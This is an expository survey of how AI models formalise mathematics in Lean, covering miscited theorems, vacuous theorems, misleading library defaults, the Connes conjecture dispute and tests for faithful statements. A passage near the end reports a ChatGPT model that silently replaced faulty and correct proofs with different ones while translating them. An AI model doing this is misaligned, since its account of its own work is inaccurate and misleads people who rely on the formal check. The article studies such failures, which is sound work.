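| Real theorem or tactic misapplied | 32.7% |
| Unfinished code | 15.2% |
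| Formatting or syntax | 4.8% |

These are shares of messages, not of proofs, and one faulty proof can produce many messages.

Most of the invented names may well refer to true results. In one example, the model had to prove that the convex hull of a set (the smallest convex set containing it) is the intersection of all convex sets that contain it. It called a theorem named `convexHull_eq_sInter`, which doesn't exist in Mathlib, but Mathlib has essentially this result under the name `convexHull_eq_iInter`. The error is closer to a miscited theorem than to a hallucinated object.

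Jiang, He and colleagues (2025), in *FATE*, found the same problem in algebra. They asked models for Lean proofs of 100 problems at the level of honours or graduate courses, and experts separately judged the informal reasoning that the models wrote first. DeepSeek-R1's informal proof was correct for 71 problems, but for 70 of those, its Lean version invented or misused something from the library. The same happened in 35 of 39 such cases for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model specialised in Lean. These counts include real theorems that the models misnamed or misapplied, so they don't measure invention alone.

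In both studies, the models wrote proofs without being able to run Lean. Newer models can usually correct a wrong name if they see the error message. On 230 *AutoformBench* tasks, each with a single missing proof, GPT-5.6 Sol solved six in one attempt without tools and 163 with tools and repeated attempts. In a test by Arnal and colleagues on 72 tasks, removing a tool for searching Mathlib made almost no difference, but removing both tools for running Lean reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 43 or 44 to four.

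### Why a failed formalisation proves little

An object may exist even if a model can't prove in Lean that it does. In Jiang and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 made 64 attempts at each of the 100 problems and produced no valid Lean proof, even though 71 of its informal proofs were correct. For 59 of the 341 tasks in *AutoformBench*, none of the nine models tested could complete the task. Those tasks come from advanced texts, and the models were given the published proofs. Formalization is often difficult because Mathlib lacks the definitions and lemmas that a proof needs, so the model has to build them first.

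Only a proof of the negation, such as `no_such_number`, would show that the object is impossible. Some existence claims have neither a proof nor a disproof. For example, if the usual axioms of mathematics are consistent, they don't decide whether there is a set of real numbers larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers.

A failed attempt is more useful when it leads to a specific missing step. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that its system exposed a gap in a proof published at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Jiang and colleagues describe a smaller case, in which DeepSeek-R1 was counting the elements of a group with 1,785 elements. Its informal count included only the identity and the elements of prime order. Writing the count in Lean required specifying the set being counted, and the model then identified the elements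 of composite order as missing.

### Checks between prose and Lean

A translator has to make many choices that the original prose leaves open, such as whether a number is an integer or a real. *Visored* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that stays closer to ordinary writing. It reads proofs in a restricted form of mathematical English, with sentences that begin "Let", "Assume" or "Then". Each "Then" statement must be proved, and a solver tries to prove it from what came before.

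Visored also checks that expressions make sense. It accepts 1/x only if it can derive x ≠ 0, and √x only if it can derive x ≥ 0. Using either expression is a small existence claim, since 1/x, for example, means the number whose product with x is 1. An expression with no value, such as 1/0, is therefore an error in the proof. Visored can export an accepted proof to Lean for a second check, but the exported proofs are typically about 250 times as long as hand-written ones.

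With Claude writing the proofs, Visored accepted solutions to 222 of 244 problems, mostly from competitions. Zhai and colleagues added rules to the program as they worked through these same problems, so the figure doesn't predict its success on new ones. Constructing an object remained difficult. One of the 22 unsolved problems, from the 1993 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks whether there is a function f on the positive whole numbers such that:

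- f(1) = 2,
- f(f(n)) = f(n) + n for every n,
- f(n) < f(n + 1) for every n.

One such function multiplies n by the golden ratio, about 1.618, and rounds to the nearest whole number. Zhai and colleagues attribute the failure to missing features in Visored, not to the mathematics being too hard for Claude.

### How much research 2026 systems can formalise

In late 2025, Le Duc and Liberti said formalisation was taking much longer than they had expected, and warned readers not to treat any of their proofs as correct yet. According to *EconCSLib* (2026), frontier models became good enough in early 2026 for non-trivial Lean verification of research papers, at a cost that was "non-trivial but manageable". Later that year, Anthropic released a complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

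*AutoformBench*, from November 2026, gives the broadest recent measurement. Its 341 tasks come from 24 advanced sources in many fields, and each model had a budget of $200 per task. GPT-6 Astra completed 281 tasks, or 82%. It introduced new definitions in 73% of its solutions, and most of its proof code went into supporting results. However, human experts wrote and checked the Lean statements beforehand, so the scores don't measure how well the models translate statements into Lean.

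Bai and colleagues checked statements as well as proofs. Their system, running on GPT-5.6 Terra, produced Lean versions of 20 papers in mathematical optimisation, all without `sorry`. Experts then compared 494 definitions, theorems and other items with the originals and judged 473 faithful. The other 21 had also compiled. The papers all come from one field, for which the team had first built a library of background results.

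Each paper used between 11 million and 275 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Length was a poor guide to token use, since a five-page paper from 1983 used about 48 million. *Beyond the Library* reports a much lower cost of about $5 per problem. Its system formalised the main theorems of seven research papers, but it also solved university competition problems, so the average may be a poor estimate of the cost for a research paper.

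## Contradictory hypotheses and wrong definitions that a proof assistant accepts

If a proof introduces an even prime greater than 2, Lean requires a proof that such a number exists, and nobody can supply one. If the writer instead makes the number a hypothesis of the theorem, Lean requires no such proof:

```lean
theorem one_is_zero (n : ℕ) (h_even : Even n) (h_prime : Nat.Prime n)
    (h_gt : 2 < n) : (1 : ℕ) = 0 :=
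  False.elim (no_such_number ⟨n, h_even, h_prime, h_gt⟩)
```

This theorem states that if a natural number n is even, prime and greater than 2, then 1 = 0. The proof uses `no_such_number`, the earlier theorem that no number has all three properties, to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. It then applies `False.elim`, which derives any conclusion from a contradiction. Lean accepts the theorem without a warning, and `#print axioms` lists nothing unusual.

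Lean correctly accepts the theorem, which is vacuously true. It can't be used to prove that 1 = 0, because that would require a number that meets all three hypotheses, and none exists. But a reader who sees the conclusion may wrongly assume that the hypotheses are consistent.

A translation can produce such a theorem by accident. The faulty proof about groups of three people needs a symmetric Latin square T with x in row x and column x. Suppose a model can't prove in Lean that T exists for every n, so it adds T to the hypotheses. The new theorem is that the groups exist for every n ≥ 3 and every such T. Lean accepts a correct proof of this, even though the original claim was false for even n, because no such T exists when n is even and the theorem is vacuously true in those cases.

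### Structures without instances

Someone who formalises a paper often defines its new objects as a structure, which is a list of data and conditions. The conditions can contradict each other:

```lean
structure BigEvenPrime where
  n : ℕ
  even : Even n
  prime : Nat.Prime n
  gt_two : 2 < n

theorem square_is_seven (p : BigEvenPrime) : p.n ^ 2 = 7 :=
  False.elim (no_such_number ⟨p.n, p.even, p.prime, p.gt_two⟩)

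example : IsEmpty BigEvenPrime :=      -- the structure has no instance
  ⟨fun p => no_such_number ⟨p.n, p.even, p.prime, p.gt_two⟩⟩
```

Lean checks that each condition is a meaningful statement, but not that any object satisfies all of them. The problem is harder to see than in `one_is_zero`, because the theorem mentions only `p : BigEvenPrime` and the conditions may be in another file. A writer who never tries to construct an instance can build a long theory on such a structure without an error.

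For some structures, nobody knows whether an instance exists. If someone formalised Ishida's theorem about the Moore graph of degree 57, for example, nobody could yet say whether the formal theorem was vacuous.

### Familiar names with different meanings

A theorem can also have satisfiable hypotheses but say something other than what its words suggest. One cause is that functions in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. Mathlib therefore gives division by zero the value 0. This gives some existence claims a witness that they shouldn't have:

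```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

No real number has reciprocal 0, but Lean accepts 0 as one. The translator should have added the condition x ≠ 0.

Mathlib also sets the derivative to 0 wherever a function isn't differentiable. Suppose an informal proof introduces a nonconstant function on the real line with derivative 0 everywhere. No such function exists, by the mean value theorem. But if "has derivative 0 everywhere" is translated as `∀ x, deriv f x = 0`, the function that is 0 for negative x and 1 for all other x satisfies the formal conditions. Its derivative is 0 everywhere except at x = 0, where the function jumps and Mathlib supplies the default value. Adding `Differentiable ℝ f` to the conditions excludes this function.

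People make similar mistakes outside Lean. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) describes one in a published paper by Charikar and Pabbaraju about sets of strings, called languages. A procedure adds languages to a list one at a time. For each new language L, it looks for collections of listed languages that include L and whose languages share only finitely many strings. It stores the collection whose languages share the most strings, along with the number of shared strings. If there is no such collection, it stores the empty collection and the number 0.

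The paper claimed that the stored collection remains the best choice as the list grows. This fails for two infinite languages A and B with no string in common, if A is added first. The only collection containing A is then A by itself, which has infinitely many strings, so the procedure stores the defaults. When it then places B ahead of A, the collection of A and B qualifies, but the stored collection is still empty and so doesn't contain A. Li and Zhang found this counterexample during formalisation. They repaired the proof by showing that no qualifying collection has more common strings than the stored number, which is enough for the main theorem.

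A formal theorem may also leave out a property that makes the result interesting. *A Machine-Checked Proof that Gardam's Ã₂ Lattice Does Not Have Unique Products* (2026) is an example. A group has unique products if, for any non-empty finite subsets A and B, some element equals ab for exactly one choice of a in A and b in B. A group that contains a finite subgroup with more than one element can't have this property, since A and B can both be that subgroup. The theorem is therefore interesting only if the group is torsion-free, meaning that no element except the identity has finite order. The Lean proof doesn't cover torsion-freeness, which the paper says it takes from Gardam's work.

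Similarly, Xie notes a gap in one of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026. The manuscript presents two elements a and b with ab = 1 but ba ≠ 1, in an algebraic structure built from a group. By a known theorem, the group would then be "non-sofic", which roughly means that finite permutations can't approximate it. The Lean statement doesn't include this consequence, so the consequence rests on the cited theorem rather than on Lean's check.

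### The dispute over the Connes rigidity conjecture

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results, including a disproof of a conjecture that Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. According to OpenAI, a model found the argument, people prepared the manuscript with the same model, and the model then formalised the argument in Lean.

The conjecture concerns the von Neumann algebra of a group, an algebra of operators built from the group's multiplication. Different groups can have the same algebra. For example, the numbers 0 to 3 form a group under addition modulo 4, and the pairs of bits form a group under addition in each position without carrying. Both groups have four elements, and both have an algebra equivalent to lists of four complex numbers. But the groups are different, because 1 has order 4 in the first group (it takes four 1s to sum to 0) and no element of the second group has order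 4.

Connes conjectured that a countable group with two further properties never shares its algebra with a different group. The first property is ICC, short for "infinite conjugacy classes". A group is ICC if every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates hgh⁻¹, where h runs through the group. The integers under addition are not ICC because each integer's only conjugate is itself.

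The second is Kazhdan's property (T), which concerns the ways a group can act on vectors by linear maps that preserve length, possibly in infinitely many dimensions. A group has property (T) if there are a finite set S of its elements and a number ε > 0 such that, in any such action where some unit vector is moved by less than ε by every element of S, some nonzero vector is fixed by the whole group. The definition would change if the unit vector could be different for each element of S, so the order of the words matters here as well. The integers do not have property (T). Let the integer n rotate the plane by n times a small positive angle. For any S and ε, if the angle is small enough, every element of S moves every unit vector by less than ε, but no nonzero vector is fixed by the whole group.

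Neither property implies the other. Every finite group has property (T), but a finite group with more than one element is not ICC. The group of permutations of the whole numbers that move only finitely many numbers is ICC but does not have property (T). The group of 3 × 3 integer matrices with determinant 1 has both properties.

A counterexample to the conjecture therefore needs two non-isomorphic ICC groups with property (T) that have the same algebra. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, explains how OpenAI's construction is supposed to achieve this. The construction combines a group H with each of two abelian groups, D₁ and D₂, on which H acts. In D₁ every element except the identity has order 2, while D₂ has elements of order 4, much as in the example with four elements. H has no elements of finite order except the identity. So the group built from D₂ has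 elements of order 4 and the one built from D₁ has none, which proves that they are not isomorphic.

The ICC property also requires every non-identity element of D₁ to have an infinite orbit under H. Because D₁ is abelian, the conjugates of such an element are just the elements to which H moves it. The same applies to D₂.

In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, posted the abstract of a paper by J. L. Nielsen that calls OpenAI's disproof invalid. According to the abstract, the paper traces the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean code and finds "two independent paths to failure". The abstract also says that Lean accepts a formal version of both obstructions with no errors and no `sorry`, and that the conjecture remains open. Nielsen may be the source of the allegation about an infinite centre that Sra mentions. An infinite centre would invalidate the disproof, because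 each element of the centre is conjugate only to itself, so the group would not be ICC.

OpenAI's Lean code could in principle be free of errors and still have this fault. A correct definition of ICC is short:

```lean
def IsICC (G : Type*) [Group G] : Prop :=
  ∀ g : G, g ≠ 1 → (conjugatesOf g).Infinite
```

If a translator forgot `g ≠ 1 →`, no group would be ICC, because the identity's only conjugate is itself. If the definition required only some element to have infinitely many conjugates, groups with an infinite centre could qualify. Both wrong versions would have the same name as the correct one, `IsICC`.

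However, Nielsen's formal obstructions could have the same kind of fault. Suppose that one Lean file proves that a group is ICC and another proves that the same group, under the same definition, is not. Combining the two would prove 1 = 0 in one line with no hypotheses, which would mean that Lean or its axioms are inconsistent. The two files much more likely concern different groups or different definitions. Compiling the code cannot settle which side is right, so someone has to compare the statements.

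Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, surveyed 18 assessments of the ten results. Only one covers the Connes disproof. It reports that the main construction is sound and that no substantive error was found, but it comes from the audit's own project, not from a journal's referees. The audit also describes a mistaken objection to another of the ten results. Software that extracted text from a PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success. The reviewer's objection was plausible for the altered formula, but the manuscript didn't contain that formula.

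Zhou, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, constructed a different pair of groups and claims that they have all the properties needed to disprove the conjecture. Zhou keeps both H and the abelian group fixed and changes only how H acts. Even if OpenAI's groups had an infinite centre, Zhou's counterexample would be unaffected, so Nielsen needs a second argument to conclude that the conjecture remains open. Both constructions use the same general method to show that the algebras are the same, so an error in that method could affect both. Zhou's paper is a preprint, and Lean checked only selected parts of it. *Lean Pool* (2026), an AI-maintained archive of formalised mathematics, lists a formalisation of Zhou's result as "conditional", which normally means that some steps are assumed.

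The conjecture therefore seems more likely false than true, but OpenAI's full claim has less support. OpenAI claims to have found infinitely many different groups with the same algebra, not just two. According to MathWorld, this would answer Sorin Popa's question of whether only finitely many ICC groups with property (T) can share an algebra. Zhou's pair does not answer that question.

### How often formal statements are wrong

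In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's formal statements are unprovable. They had GPT-5.1 read 109 Mathlib files and propose facts that mathematicians take for granted but the library lacks. It proposed 9,148, rejected about a third as mathematically wrong, and tried to fix the Lean errors in the rest. They then discarded statements that still didn't compile or that a standard tactic proved at once, which left 4,028. Seven models or model settings together proved 1,506 of these.

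Experts then tried to prove 138 of the statements that no model had proved. They proved 107 and failed on the other 31 (22%). The most common fault in those 31 was a missing hypothesis, such as the condition that a function is integrable or that a set is not empty. If the sample is representative, about 570 of the 4,028 statements (14%) can't be proved as written. This estimate is rough because the experts took up to two statements from each source file instead of sampling at random, and because a failed attempt doesn't prove that a statement is false.

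This audit provides little evidence about vacuous theorems. A missing hypothesis usually makes a statement too strong and therefore false, so Lean will never accept a proof of it. Contradictory hypotheses make a statement easy to prove, so a vacuous lemma would more likely be among the 1,506 that the models proved, which the experts didn't sample. The filter for statements that a tactic proves immediately may have removed some vacuous lemmas, but only those whose contradiction is easy to find.

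GPT-5.1 was unreliable at judging its own proposals. Liu and colleagues checked 53 proposals it had rejected and found that 46% were valid.

In the best comparison so far for whole papers, by Bai and colleagues, about 4% of the translated items were unfaithful. Sometimes the error is in the paper itself. Li and Zhang's library covers 405 claims from 30 papers on language generation, and they list 14 as inconsistent or contradicted as stated. A translator who corrects such a claim without saying so produces a true theorem that the paper doesn't contain.

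Models also replace proofs when translating them into Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) questions the relation between OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Lean version. According to *A new study reveals that AI can produce computer-verified mathematical proofs* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the three researchers gave a ChatGPT model a true statement with a faulty proof and asked for a Lean translation. The model replaced the faulty argument with a valid one without saying so, and Lean accepted it. The model also replaced a proof that was already correct. The theorems in these tests were neither vacuous nor wrongly stated, so the problem was confined to the proofs. Hetzscholdt credits the summary's text to ChatGPT-6, so its details need checking against the paper.

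### Tests for a formal statement, and what they miss

The most direct test for a vacuous theorem is to prove in Lean that something meets all the hypotheses at once. For a structure, this means constructing one example. `BigEvenPrime` fails this test immediately. For a Moore graph of degree 57, the test would require solving an open problem.

One instance may not be enough. The theorem about groups of three has an instance for n = 3, but its hypotheses cannot hold for any even n. An instance may also be too simple to tell us much. The one-element group satisfies `IsICC` because it has no other elements to check. A better choice is the object someone intends to apply the theorem to, or one instance for each case it is supposed to cover.

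A complementary test is to keep the hypotheses, replace the conclusion with `False`, and ask a model or an automated prover for a proof. If Lean accepts one, the theorem is vacuous. If the search fails, the hypotheses may still be contradictory. The test takes little enough compute to run on every theorem in a project, but it doesn't find wrong definitions. The conditions on the step function, for example, are consistent.

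One can find a wrong definition by testing it on objects for which the answer is known, including some that it should exclude. A translator could check that `IsICC` accepts the group of permutations that move finitely many whole numbers and rejects the integers. The version that omits the exception for the identity fails the first check. The version that requires only one element with infinitely many conjugates passes both, but it wrongly accepts the group of pairs made of one of those permutations and an integer. The most useful examples are often extreme ones, such as zero, the empty set or a function with a jump, because they reveal default values and missing conditions. One can also prove that the definition is equivalent to one that someone else wrote.

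None of these tests shows that the theorem is the one the author meant, so someone who knows the subject still has to read it. Li and Zhang divide this work into three levels:

1. The reader compares the assumptions and conclusion of each theorem with the paper.
2. The reader also compares the algorithms and constructions.
3. The reader also compares the intermediate lemmas and how they depend on each other.

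At the first level, a reader can notice an added hypothesis or a dropped condition. Checking whether the Lean proof follows the written one requires the third level. Li and Zhang's software also records a fingerprint of every definition and statement that a reader has approved, so a later change triggers a new check of the affected part.

Authors can make it easier to check Lean statements against a paper. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that lists its theorems next to the Lean statements and shows where they differ. One formal definition requires every vertex of a graph to have degree at least 7, while the paper requires only 5. This makes the formal result narrower, but according to the paper, every random graph it uses has a larger degree anyway.

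Reading a statement can take far less time than reading its proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Singal, in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*, reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative declared full confidence in it a day later. Nobody can read that much code in a day, but if Lean accepts the proof and it uses only the standard axioms, a reader needs to examine only the final statement and the definitions it depends on. Singal also reports that Jennifer Nielsen, apparently the author of the Connes objection, claimed that the code doesn't prove the hypothesis. To support such a claim, a critic has to identify the wrong definition or axiom, which other readers can then look up.
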